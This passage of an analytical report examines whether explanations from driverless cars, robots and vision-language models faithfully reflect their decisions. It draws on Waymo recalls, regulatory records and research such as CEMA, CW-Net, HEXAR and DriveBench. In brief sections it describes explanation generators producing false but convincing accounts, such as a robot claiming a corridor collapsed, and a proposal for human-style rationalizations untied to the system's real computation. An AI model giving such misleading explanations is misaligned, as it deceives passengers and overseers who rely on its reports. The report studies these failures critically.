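The two explanations may be about different events. The recall report lists an incident on the day of the Atlanta drive, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded, but it doesn't name the city. The Atlanta car may have had no view of the lights. But the recall shows that poor visibility could not explain the wider pattern, because the cars it describes had already recognised the bus and were yielding to it. By then the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes, according to Michigan Public (2025).

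A software repair is also a rough test of the suspected cause. Waymo finished installing this one on 17 November 2025, and the passes continued. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations in question had happened after Waymo said the update was in place. So either the repair did not fully remove the cause Waymo had named, or there were other causes. The update also changed other behaviour around school buses, so even if the passes had stopped, that would not have proved the diagnosis.

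At least one later pass seems to have resulted from a remote agent's wrong answer, rather than from the software misjudging the situation as in the passes covered by the recall. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the board has yet to determine the probable cause. To a bystander, this pass would have looked much like those in the recall.

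### Closed freeways and an "and/or"

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Elliot Slade was in one of them with his fiancée. He wrote that "a remote operator or something" told them to keep their seat belts on just before the car sped up, according to BroBible's *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police*. He told a local television station that nobody answered their calls during the drive and that a representative called only after the car had stopped in a residential street, as quoted in The Washington Times (2026). The couple were offered free rides, but neither report mentions a reason for the car's actions.

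The reason Waymo later gave the regulator does not establish what happened in Slade's car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are different errors, because in the first the software had recognised the zone but treated something else as more urgent. The "and/or" may be good enough for a recall covering 3,871 vehicles and several incidents, but a rider can't learn from it why a particular car did what it did.

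Waymo's flood recall of the same month is more specific. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that was possibly impassable. By this account, the fault came after detection, as in Tempe.

Much like the school bus repair, the freeway repair did not stop the problem. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June with software that it said recognised construction zones better and gave them higher priority. Between 1 October and 6 November its cars entered closed lanes eight more times, and three did so on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the 9 November incidents came days after another update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed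 lanes. California then barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

The recall that followed, on 19 November, covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. Its public statement gave the recall's purpose, "to strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates closed freeway lanes", but not a cause. A second recall on the same day came closer to identifying a cause. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic until something briefly obstructed the officer, though a bystander might well have reported that the car ignored the police.

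### What the official records keep

In the United States, the main federal source on crashes is a 2021 NHTSA order, since amended. It requires companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. The report form has fields for the time, place, injuries, damage and a narrative of what happened, but none for the message on the passenger's screen. Companies may claim that the narrative is confidential business information, in which case the public file shows only a note that it has been withheld. Tesla made this claim for its narratives in 2025, while Waymo's were generally readable.

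A car that passes a school bus without hitting anything may never appear in these files. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of media reports. During an investigation, it can ask for much more. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), its letter to Waymo about the buses, NHTSA demands video of any remote assistance and a rendering of the car's planned paths alongside the predicted movements of other road users. It also asks for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each possible violation, with extra views of perception and planning where the video doesn't make the behaviour clear. No other public document comes as close to requiring a faithful explanation, although the explanation goes to the regulator rather than to passengers.

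None of the letter's twelve requests explicitly mentions messages to riders. One is for information about what warning people inside and outside the vehicle would have had of the fault. Another covers all documents relating to each complaint, and the letter defines documents broadly enough to include recordings and electronic messages. If a rider complained, the file might therefore include a transcript of the support call, but the public might still not see it. In the public copy of Waymo's reply to a different NHTSA investigation in 2026, the space after the request for numbers of complaints and reports is blank.

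Recall reports are public, but they describe a defect across a fleet. The form has a heading for the cause, which Waymo left empty in both the school-bus and the construction-zone reports, putting its causal account under the description of the defect instead. Manufacturers have to notify owners of a recall, but Waymo owns all its cars, so in both cases it stated that no notices were needed. Someone who was riding in a recalled taxi when it drove into a construction site therefore gets no letter about the fault.

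California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes collision reports written by the companies. The state's Public Utilities Commission also requires data on stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. These would include many of the moments when riders ask what is going on. Waymo usually claims confidentiality for these figures, but it voluntarily released those for the power cut. A stop counts only if the car needs help, and Waymo says that need is sometimes uncertain.

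Event data recorders, the "black boxes" of ordinary cars, store a few seconds of speed, braking and similar measurements around a crash. The European Union requires them in all new cars. UN rules for automated lane keeping require a second recorder, which logs when the system was switched on or off, when it issued a takeover request to the driver, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use these records to establish that a car braked and whether software was driving, but the recorders do not log which object made the planner brake or what the screen displayed.

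Legal rights to an explanation don't ensure that passengers learn why a vehicle acted as it did. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, such as those about credit or employment, but leaves vehicles largely to the separate rules for approving them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for independent inspectors to look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so its authorisation rules did not yet apply to taxis in 2026. According to 凤凰网, the mandatory standard that China was finalising in June 2026 would require cars to cope on their own if they lose their remote link. The standard might prevent another incident like the one in Wuhan, but it doesn't cover what passengers are told.

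All these sources mainly cover dramatic events such as crashes, blocked ring roads and police chases. If a taxi brakes for a radar reflection but tells its passenger it braked for a pedestrian, no report is written as long as no one is hurt and the car moves on. The cases therefore can't show how often everyday explanations are wrong. Companies also write most of the reports, and they have legal and commercial reasons to choose one true description over another. Cruise's first reports show the risk of relying on company accounts alone. The NTSB's Tempe investigation is stronger evidence because outsiders had access to the data and published what they found.

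A regulator could make such comparisons possible for ordinary rides by requiring companies to store each message to a passenger, with its time, next to the planner's log for the same moment. None of the rules described here requires this, and tests of deployed vehicles would also need both records.

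## Explanations computed from the system that plans the motion

A planner's log lists what the software detected and which path it chose, but someone still has to work out which entries led to that choice. Several research groups have written software that does this by rerunning the planner or rebuilding part of it. Because these methods use the system that made the decision, they are the most likely to produce faithful explanations.

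The alternative is to train a separate model on the vehicle's behaviour. In *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) trained a tree-based model to predict a car's actions from annotated driving data. It predicted 75% of the test actions correctly. For the other 25%, any explanation taken from the tree would have been for an action the car did not take.

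### Rewinding the scene

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CEMA, a program that answers passengers' questions by simulating what else could have happened. In the main example, another vehicle cuts in front of a driverless car and then slows to turn right. The driverless car moves into the left lane, and a passenger asks, "Why did you change lanes?"

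The car's planner predicts several possible destinations and paths for each nearby vehicle. It simulates many combinations and chooses the manoeuvres that score best on journey time, smoothness, avoiding collisions and reaching the destination. CEMA uses the same prediction and simulation methods. It rewinds the recorded scene to a moment before the lane change, then simulates 100 futures from there, varying how the other vehicles behave. The car changes lanes in only some of these futures.

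CEMA compares the two groups to find what the car gained by changing lanes. Suppose the car changes lanes in 60 of 100 futures and reaches its destination in 20 seconds on average, against 26 seconds in the other 40, while collisions and smoothness hardly differ. Journey time differs most, so CEMA produces the explanation "To decrease the time to reach the goal." Gyevnar and colleagues call this a teleological explanation, meaning one that gives the goal of an action.

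The passenger may then ask why changing lanes was faster. Answering this requires a mechanistic explanation, which names what other vehicles did. CEMA rewinds further, to the start of the car's previous action, and describes each future with yes-or-no features such as "vehicle 1 decelerates" or "vehicle 1 is slower than us". It fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from these features whether the car changes lanes. If vehicle 1 decelerates in 55 of the 60 futures with a lane change but in only 8 of the other 40, that feature gets a large weight. CEMA then generates the explanation, "Because the other vehicle is slower than us and is decelerating."

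CEMA does this separately for the periods before and after the lane change starts. Otherwise, the effects of a feature that encouraged the lane change early and discouraged it later could cancel out. The split also let CEMA find another part of the cause, that vehicle 1 had been going faster than the car when it cut in.

CEMA therefore ranks causes by correlation. These correlations are stronger evidence of causation than correlations in recorded traffic would be, because the simulation itself varies what the other vehicles do, much as an experimenter would. Some features still occur together, however. A vehicle about to turn right usually also slows down, so CEMA may identify the turn as a cause when the planner responded only to the speed.

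In four simulated scenarios, CEMA's answers agreed with explanations written by experts. It found the same main causes when the researchers increased the number of vehicles in the lane-change scene to 20, which gave it 180 features to choose from, most of them irrelevant. It also identified the causes correctly from only a few simulated futures, and its answers barely changed when the researchers made the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour vaguer. This is good evidence that CEMA can cope with noise, but it doesn't show that CEMA can cope with predictions that are consistently wrong. For example, if every simulated driver brakes earlier than real drivers do, running more simulations won't correct the error.

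Gyevnar and colleagues say that CEMA can use any model that can simulate the scene, including one trained on recorded traffic. If that model chose the simulated car's actions instead of the car's own planner, CEMA would explain the model's decisions, which might have different causes from those of the real planner's decisions.

CEMA would also have trouble identifying the radar reflection as the reason the taxi braked. If it rewound to before the reflection, the phantom object would be missing from every simulated future, because nothing in the simulation would produce it. If it rewound to just afterwards, the object would be present in every future as a fixed obstacle. Either way, the object's presence would not vary, so the regression could not give it any weight. CEMA could find the phantom only if the planner classified it as a vehicle that might drive away.

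CEMA can't yet process passengers' questions in ordinary speech, so the researchers coded each question by hand, including which action it referred to and when. *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* (Gyevnar, 2024) leaves language processing to future work.

### A formal cause in a decision model

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023) use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for choosing actions whose results are uncertain. It contains the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. Solving it produces a policy, which assigns an action to each state. The researchers write this calculation as a set of equations so that a program can change one variable and compute the effect.

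They give the example of a car that has stopped behind a truck. A passenger may wonder whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass, or having technical trouble. Suppose, to make the example concrete, that the policy is:

wait = truck ahead AND (oncoming traffic OR fog)

All three conditions are true. Without the truck, the car would drive on, so the truck passes the simple test for a cause. With the truck there, either the traffic or the fog would be enough to keep the car waiting. Removing just one of them would not change what the car does, so the test doesn't identify either as a cause, as with the two fires approaching a house.

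Nashed and colleagues avoid this by using a definition from Halpern and Pearl. A variable X with the value x is a "weak cause" of an action if:

1. X has the value x, and the car takes the action.
2. There is a set of other variables, W, such that changing X and also giving W certain new values makes the car do something else.
3. With X back at x, the car takes the action again, even if some or all of the variables in W have their new values.

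When testing whether the oncoming traffic is a cause, W is the fog. In clear weather, the car would wait if there were oncoming traffic and overtake if there were none, so the traffic is a cause. By the same reasoning, the fog is also a cause.

Their algorithm also ranks causes by Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. A cause scores 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that have to change before that cause makes a difference. The truck scores 1, while the traffic and the fog score ½ each, so a screen with room for one reason would list the truck.

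The same method can be used to look for causes in different parts of the decision model, which gives four types of explanation that can all be true of the same decision. An explanation based on state factors might be that there is oncoming traffic. One based on rewards might be that a collision is far worse than a delay, and one based on probabilities might be that the truck will probably move soon. The fourth type is based on the states the car could reach later and how good they are.

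In a study of 189 people, participants preferred these explanations to those from older methods that use rules of thumb to pick out important factors. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible. Whether they are faithful depends on whether the equations describe the policy the car actually uses.

The equations also have to include the real cause. The passenger behind the truck wondered if there was a technical problem, but an explanation computed from a decision model with no variable for a faulty sensor could never identify that cause. A real car's model would also be far larger than this example, and Nashed and colleagues offer approximations for when exact calculation is impractical.

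### Replanning to answer "why not?"

Many robots plan whole tasks rather than movements over the next few seconds. A task planner has a list of possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it produces, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. In *Explainable Planning* (2017), Fox, Long and Magazzeni proposed answering questions such as "why this action and not that one?" by making the planner use the other action and comparing the new plan with the original.

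A hospital robot might go to its charger before delivering a blood sample. If a nurse asks why it didn't deliver the sample first, the software adds that order of tasks as a constraint and runs the planner again. If the planner finds no workable plan because the battery would run out on the way, the robot can give that as the reason. If it finds a plan that takes 14 minutes instead of 11, the reason is that delivering the sample first would take three minutes longer.

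Sometimes the new plan will be better than the original, because planners often stop searching before they have compared every possibility. The correct explanation is then that the search never reached the nurse's plan. That answer would be useful to an engineer, but a designer might be tempted to leave it out because it makes the robot look incompetent.

Replanning does test the decision, because it runs the same planner again with one thing changed, but it relies on the robot's own model of the building. If that model wrongly shows a door as locked, the robot will explain that the shorter route is blocked. This explanation is faithful to the planner's reasoning but inaccurate about the building, and a nurse who has just walked through the door will know it is wrong.

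### Explanations fitted to the listener's beliefs

A complete explanation of a long plan would be tedious, so some researchers choose what to include based on what the listener already believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues describe such a method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). The robot has its own model of the task and an estimate of the listener's model. If its plan looks poor under the listener's model, the software searches for the smallest set of corrections to that model that would make the plan look best under both.

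Suppose a rescue robot takes the long way round a damaged building. Its supervisor thinks it should use a short corridor. She believes that the corridor is level and that the robot can climb steps, but the corridor has a high step and the robot can't climb steps. She needs both corrections. If she hears only about the step, she will expect the robot to climb it, and if she hears only that the robot can't climb steps, she will see no reason for it to avoid a level corridor.

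The false explanation "The corridor has collapsed" would satisfy her with a single correction. The original method excludes it by allowing only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati showed that without this restriction, the same process can produce false explanations that still have the other properties of a good one. A program that looks for the shortest convincing explanation would then choose the collapse, even if nobody intended any harm.

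The restriction prevents false statements but doesn't guarantee that the supervisor understands the decision. The smallest set of corrections leaves her other mistakes uncorrected, and the plan may look best to her partly because of one of them. Because learning another true fact could make her doubt the plan again, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues also defined a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else she learns from the robot's model.

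These explanations can also be hard for the public to follow. Omeiza criticises an earlier algorithm by Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues for not putting its explanations of a robot's plans into ordinary language. Translating them into ordinary language adds another step where errors can occur.

### Putting concepts inside a learned planner

The methods described so far change a readable fact and rerun the planner. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) instead altered a neural-network planner so that its decisions pass through concepts people can read. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) ran on a real car belonging to the driverless-taxi company Motional.

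The original planner takes in a list of detected objects and evaluates 146 possible trajectories. It converts each trajectory, together with the scene, into a long list of numbers, and a final layer scores how closely the trajectory resembles human driving. The car follows the trajectory with the highest score.

Kenny and colleagues replaced the final layer with two parts. A concept classifier, C, turns the long list of numbers, z, into scores for eight or ten concepts, depending on the version, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to another vehicle". A new scoring layer, R′, then rates the trajectory from the concept scores alone, so the rating is R′(C(z)). They trained C on labelled driving scenes and R′ to copy the original planner's choices, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, the altered planner's driving performance differed from the original's by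 less than 1%.

The safety driver could see the concept scores on a dashboard display. On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But just before each stop, the display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with much the same scores. This resembles the case of the taxi and the radar reflection, except that here the explanation was faithful but inaccurate, and it corrected the driver's plausible guess.

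The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Engineers later found that the planner had no input for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the rider. A separate emergency system had braked each time. The low score gave the driver a good reason to be careful, but the driver couldn't tell from it what had stopped the car.

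In a third test, the car stopped near a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver attributed the stop to the zone. The display showed nearby parked cars as the cause. When the driver moved the car away from them, the score fell and the car drove on. This supports the display's explanation, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else.

Most online participants who watched recordings of these events changed their minds in the right direction after seeing the concept scores (27 of 30 members of the public and 8 of 9 Motional drivers and engineers). Participants whose understanding improved also tended to get better at predicting what the car would do if something changed.

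A larger study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person drove while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers picked moments when the human driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour. In surprising scenes, people who saw the concepts understood the situation better than people who saw only speed and steering. The concepts couldn't have caused the car's movements in these recordings, so although the study shows that people can use such explanations, it isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful.

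### How far "causally faithful" goes

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the concept scores are the only input to the layer that rates trajectories. This is a much better argument for faithfulness than how plausible an explanation sounds. A large enough change in the concept scores would make the car choose another trajectory, whereas the words of an ordinary after-the-fact explanation could change completely without affecting the car.

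The parked-cars test used a simpler version without this safeguard. The concept classifier sat beside the original scoring layer and didn't influence the decision. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this version may be less faithful. Its explanation still held up in a rough test on the track, but that result can't be attributed to the safeguard.

Even in the full version, a concept's name may not describe what its score measures. On driving scenes not used in training, the average precision across concepts was 23%, so when the classifier marked a concept as present, it was usually wrong. Kenny and colleagues reply that such errors are useful because they reveal what the planner has failed to learn to distinguish. That is reasonable for an engineer looking for faults, but a passenger who reads "close to another vehicle" will take the label literally.

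The scores can also carry information unrelated to their names, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how these models often learn to encode extra details of the input in their concept scores because doing so improves their performance on the task. The decision then depends partly on information that the labels don't describe. In image recognition tests, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in an older model whose final layer read continuous concept values, but no sign of it in a newer design.

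CW-Net's scores are continuous too, and its labels give another reason to suspect leakage. A label such as "intersection" describes the whole scene, so it applies equally to all 146 trajectories. To choose among them as well as the original planner did, the new layer probably relies on small differences in the scores that the labels don't explain. De Santis, a researcher interviewed by MIT News about concept models in general, warned that such models might use concepts nobody knows about.

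The display shows only how strongly each concept is present, and several can be present at once. Because the scoring layer is itself a small neural network, the concept with the highest score may not be the one that determined the trajectory. An engineer could find out which concept did by lowering one score at a time and checking whether the planner still planned a stop. For the phantom vehicle, this would be a more direct test than removing the cone, which showed only that the cone wasn't responsible.

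CW-Net also explains only the planner, and other parts of the car can brake. Tomov (2026), one of the researchers, overstates the case in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a post on Motional's website: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The same post describes the cyclist test, in which the emergency system braked without any concept triggering it. Kenny, quoted in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, more carefully refers to "certain guarantees".

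All these methods are harder to apply to a network that computes a trajectory directly from camera images. CEMA and the replanning methods would have no list of objects or facts to change, so engineers would have to edit the images. CW-Net needs only the network's internal numbers and labelled scenes, and Kenny and colleagues expect it to work with such networks and with vision-language-action models, although their own planner received a ready-made list of objects. In a vision-language-action model, the concept scores would have to replace the internal representation that the action head takes as input. If engineers only added the scores alongside that representation, the car would move the same way whatever the scores were.

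## Language models that explain behaviour after it has happened

Developers can also leave the planner unchanged and have a separate language model explain the planner's actions after they are over. The language model needs only some record of the event and, unlike CEMA, can take questions in ordinary speech.

### What the language model has to work with

A language model in this role has evidence for a cause only if its input contains some trace of that cause. For the hypothetical taxi that braked for a radar reflection while a man stood on the kerb, the model's likely explanation depends on its input.

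| Input | What it contains about the braking | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera video | An empty lane and a man on the kerb | Yielding to a pedestrian |
| List of detected objects | The man, and a stationary object in the lane | Either of them, or both |
| Planner's log, including what limited the path | The stationary object, marked as the limit | Braking for an object ahead |
| Controller's internal numbers | Unlabelled traces of whatever affected the braking | Depends on what developers trained the model to write about such numbers |

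With only the video, the model might still guess that a sensor had misread something, because it has general knowledge of how such cars fail, but the man on the kerb is a more obvious explanation. Even the planner's log would not show that the object in the lane was a reflection, because the radar software had made that mistake earlier.

### A text generator tied to the controller

The system that Kim and colleagues built in 2018 is an early attempt to give the text generator access to the controller's internal state. The controller, a neural network, takes the four latest frames from a dashboard camera, together with measurements such as the car's speed. It divides the picture into 240 regions and describes each region i with a list of 64 numbers, xᵢ. It then gives each region a weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes

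y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₄₀x₂₄₀

The controller uses y and a memory of earlier frames to predict the car's acceleration and change of course. The weights form the attention map. If the region with the brake lights ahead has a weight of 0.3 and a patch of sky has 0.0001, the brake lights can affect the prediction far more than the sky.

A second network writes a sentence in two parts, such as "The car slows down" and "because it is approaching a stop sign". Kim and colleagues built three versions of this network. All three receive the predicted acceleration and change of course, but they use the picture differently. The strongly aligned version uses y, the same weighted picture that the controller uses. The weakly aligned version computes its own attention map, but training penalises it for departing from the controller's map. The rationalizing version also computes its own map, without the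 penalty. In every version the researchers trained the controller first and then froze it, so the text never influenced the driving.

Some highly weighted regions may not affect the controller's output. An earlier method tested for and removed these regions, cutting the highly weighted area by about 60%. Kim and colleagues left that step for future work, so their text generator could still use such regions.

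### Training on an onlooker's guess

The text generator also needed example explanations to learn from. Kim and colleagues collected them in a dataset called BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), which covers 77 hours of human driving in 6,984 short videos. Paid annotators who knew American road rules watched the videos and imagined that they were driving instructors. For each of about 26,000 actions, they typed what the driver did in one box and why in another.

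Nobody asked the drivers why they acted, so the generator is trained on onlookers' guesses about human drivers and then used to explain a neural network. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations are rationalizations, and that no one can give a human account of what the controller was "thinking". They argue that the visible evidence usually shows why a driver acted, so the annotations reflect the typical causes of human driving.

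An annotator watching a video can reasonably infer why a driver stops at a red light. But if a driver slows down because a passenger has asked to be let out, the annotator has to choose a reason that is visible in the video. Causes specific to machines are a larger problem. People rarely brake because they have mistaken a shadow for a kerb, so annotators would hardly ever give that reason. A generator trained on their sentences would have little chance of learning to report that fault, even if the controller's attention map highlighted the shadow.

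The annotators did respond to what was in the scene. In 165 clips, two annotators described the action in identical words, and Kim and colleagues compared the wording of the reasons those annotators gave. The pairs scored 201 on a standard measure of similarity, compared with 137 for reasons from different videos with the same action. The second figure is also fairly high because cars tend to stop for the same few reasons. A text generator can therefore score quite well by giving the usual reason for an action, without finding the reason in the particular clip.

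Three human judges rated the explanations for 250 clips. A majority accepted 66.0% of those from the weakly aligned version, 64.0% from the rationalizing version, which had no link to the controller's attention, and 62.4% from the strongly aligned version, which had the most direct access to the controller. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where a stop sign could be, and that this confuses a generator working from the same regions.

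These ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and Kim and colleagues describe the benefit of alignment as greater plausibility "from a human perspective". To test faithfulness, they could have edited out a slow car mentioned in an explanation and checked whether the controller still predicted braking.

### The case for explanations that need not be accurate

Other researchers deliberately proposed explanations that need not reflect how the machine made its decision. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed that a machine should explain its action the way a person would if they had done the same thing. They pointed out that people often don't know why they did something and make up a plausible reason when pressed, yet listeners still learn something from the answer. Such explanations are quick to produce and easy for non-experts to follow. The researchers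 also expected them to build rapport, but accepted that users might need a more accurate explanation as well.

The researchers tried this with *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud as they played, and the researchers turned their remarks into rules for generating sentences. A neural network then learned to translate the state of the game and the latest move into such a sentence. Depending on the map, it picked a sentence that fitted the rules 69% to 80% of the time, while always choosing the most common type of sentence was right at most 20% of the time. A sentence counted as correct if a human player might have produced it in that position. The researchers did not compare it with the program's own computation.

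In a second experiment, 53 people watched three robots do the same task in identical ways, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One robot gave human-style reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, and since all three behaved identically, the difference came only from what they said or displayed.

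The follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), shows more clearly that people can prefer explanations that don't reflect how a decision was made. The researchers collected over 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players and trained two generators. One received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which is all a game-playing program needed to learn to play well. The other received the whole board. Of the 63 people who stated a preference, 48 had more confidence in an agent that gave the whole-board reasons, which seemed to show more planning. By similar margins, people also preferred these reasons from a robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

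Human players made the moves in the study, so neither generator could misreport a machine's decision. If a program had chosen the moves using only the 7 × 7 window, a whole-board reason could have cited a log outside that window. The preference for whole-board reasons still matters to designers, because it would reward them for giving the language model more of the scene than the planner used.

### Explaining robots from their logs

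More recent systems give the language model the robot's own records, and researchers can test these systems by deliberately causing a fault. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) did this in *HEXAR* with a home-assistance robot that could move between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend pizzas. They set up 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the way or a charging cable that disabled navigation. Each situation had three versions of the task, and each version had three wordings of the question, so every method they compared produced 180 explanations. Three of the researchers marked the explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and they almost always agreed.

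When a single language model received all the relevant logs, 73% of its explanations named the root cause and 28% contained a false statement. Explanations that named the cause without any false statement made up 66% of the total.

HEXAR, the researchers' own design, had the same information but divided the work among small programs. If one of the robot's skills has failed, HEXAR sends the question to the program written for that skill. Otherwise, a language model chooses the program. HEXAR named the cause in 97% of cases and made false statements in 7%. When the researchers ran every program and had a language model merge the answers, false statements rose to 32%. In one case, the robot hadn't fetched a coffee because it was plugged into its charger. The merged answer gave this cause but also included a false claim that the robot's plan had been wrong.

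An explanation can therefore miss the cause, or mix it with errors, even when the cause is in the input. The results may make HEXAR look better than it is, because its developers wrote the programs knowing what could go wrong. The speech program, for example, covers only one fault, a sentence too long to finish in the time allowed. The language model was also small enough to run on a home computer, and a stronger model might handle a long log better.

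*RAIDER* (2025) describes a system in which a language model runs checks on the robot before explaining a problem. The paper reports correct explanations in 88.83% of tests. In 47.4% of the failures, the model had not made all the necessary checks. In another 26.3%, it had the information it needed but drew the wrong conclusion. Most of the other failures came from matching words to the wrong objects.

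The accuracy of the explanations also depends on how the records are worded. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a language model working from a robot's internal records correctly explained every failure to locate an object. For errors in the robot's record of an object's state, such as whether a cabinet is open, it was right 78.79% of the time. Adding a dictionary of the robot's unusual terms raised this to 92.4%. A model with only camera images did considerably worse in every test. Even with the records, the model in an early trial wrongly treated a "greenish mug" as present because the records listed a green apple.

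Researchers don't always know the true cause. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) compares generated explanations of kitchen robots' failures with explanations written by experts. A language model judged how well they matched and gave a score of 0.76. Matching an expert's explanation is weaker evidence than identifying a planted fault, because the experts, like the BDD-X annotators, may be wrong. The paper also reports that models tuned on particular settings invented failure explanations in unfamiliar ones.

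### Whether driving models use the picture

A language model that explains a drive from video must at least use the video. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using a benchmark called DriveBench. They asked 12 vision-language models to answer questions about road scenes and explain their answers. The models were given clear images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and completely black images.

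One set of questions asked how a particular road user was moving and offered three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Correct with image | Correct with black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People scored 93.3% with clear images. With black images, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open questions about what would happen next and what the car should do. Another language model graded those answers, partly on how well the explanation supported them, so a well-written but invented explanation could get a high mark.

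Xie and colleagues attribute much of this to clues in the questions. A question gives the camera and the object's position in the picture, which can be enough to work out a likely answer. In the original dataset, "going straight" was also the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own next movement, although they rebalanced the answers for DriveBench.

DriveBench shows that a model can write a convincing explanation of a scene with no picture of it. The results don't prove that GPT-4o ignored the pictures it had, because it could have answered different questions correctly with and without them. The sharp falls for LLaVA-NeXT and the larger Qwen2-VL show that some models did depend on the image. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark of driving decisions, also found that every model was most accurate with both visual and language information and least accurate with neither. In DriveBench,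 several models could recognise a damaged image, but they rarely mentioned the damage unless the question did.

The models in DriveBench are old, but tests from November 2026 found related problems in newer ones. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, asked models each question twice, once with enough visual evidence to answer it and once without. For instance, a model needs more than one frame to tell whether a car is moving, so the second version might show the car but leave out the earlier frames. The model should then decline to answer. Five open models answered anyway in 30% to 71% of cases. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83% of the time when it had the evidence, but it both answered the first version correctly and declined to answer the second in only 1% of pairs.

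This failing would matter in the taxi. A model might generate the explanation "The pedestrian was about to step out", which is a claim about motion, from a single frame of a man standing still.

Training can largely prevent unsupported answers. After Nguyen and colleagues trained two of the models on such pairs, the rate of unsupported answers fell to under 2% for both, and their accuracy with sufficient evidence rose to more than 80%. The test questions were of the same kinds as the training questions, so the improvement may not carry over to other questions, such as a passenger asking "why did we stop?"

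In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) added fog, rain or snow to pictures of clear scenes and asked six small open models the same yes-or-no questions about both versions. The answer changed in 29% of pairs on average, with individual models ranging from 13% to 39%. Some answers should stay the same in bad weather, so these figures are not error rates. When the models were wrong, they often explained their answers with general safety advice or mentioned hazards, such as a wet road, that were not in the picture.

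Both studies used fairly small models, and the strongest commercial ones may do better. The questions were all about the scene or what a driver should do, so a model could answer every one correctly and still be unable to identify why a particular car braked.

### Restricting the language model to what the planner logged

One remedy is to withhold the video and give the language model only the variables that entered the decision, ideally marking the one that limited the path. The model would then have to base its explanation of the taxi's stop on "stationary object, 15 metres ahead, in lane". The input would either omit the man on the kerb or list him as an object that had not affected the path. This also makes checking easier, because software can compare each object named in the message with the log and block any message that names an object not listed there.

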